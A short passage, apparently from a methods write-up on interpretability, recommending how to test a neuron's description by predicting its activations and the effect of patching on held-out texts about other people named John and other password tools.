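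The investigator should test the final description on new texts by predicting, before running the model, where the neuron will be active and which way John's lead will move when the neuron's activation is replaced. The texts should include passages about other people named John and about other password tools, because random text would make the test too easy.
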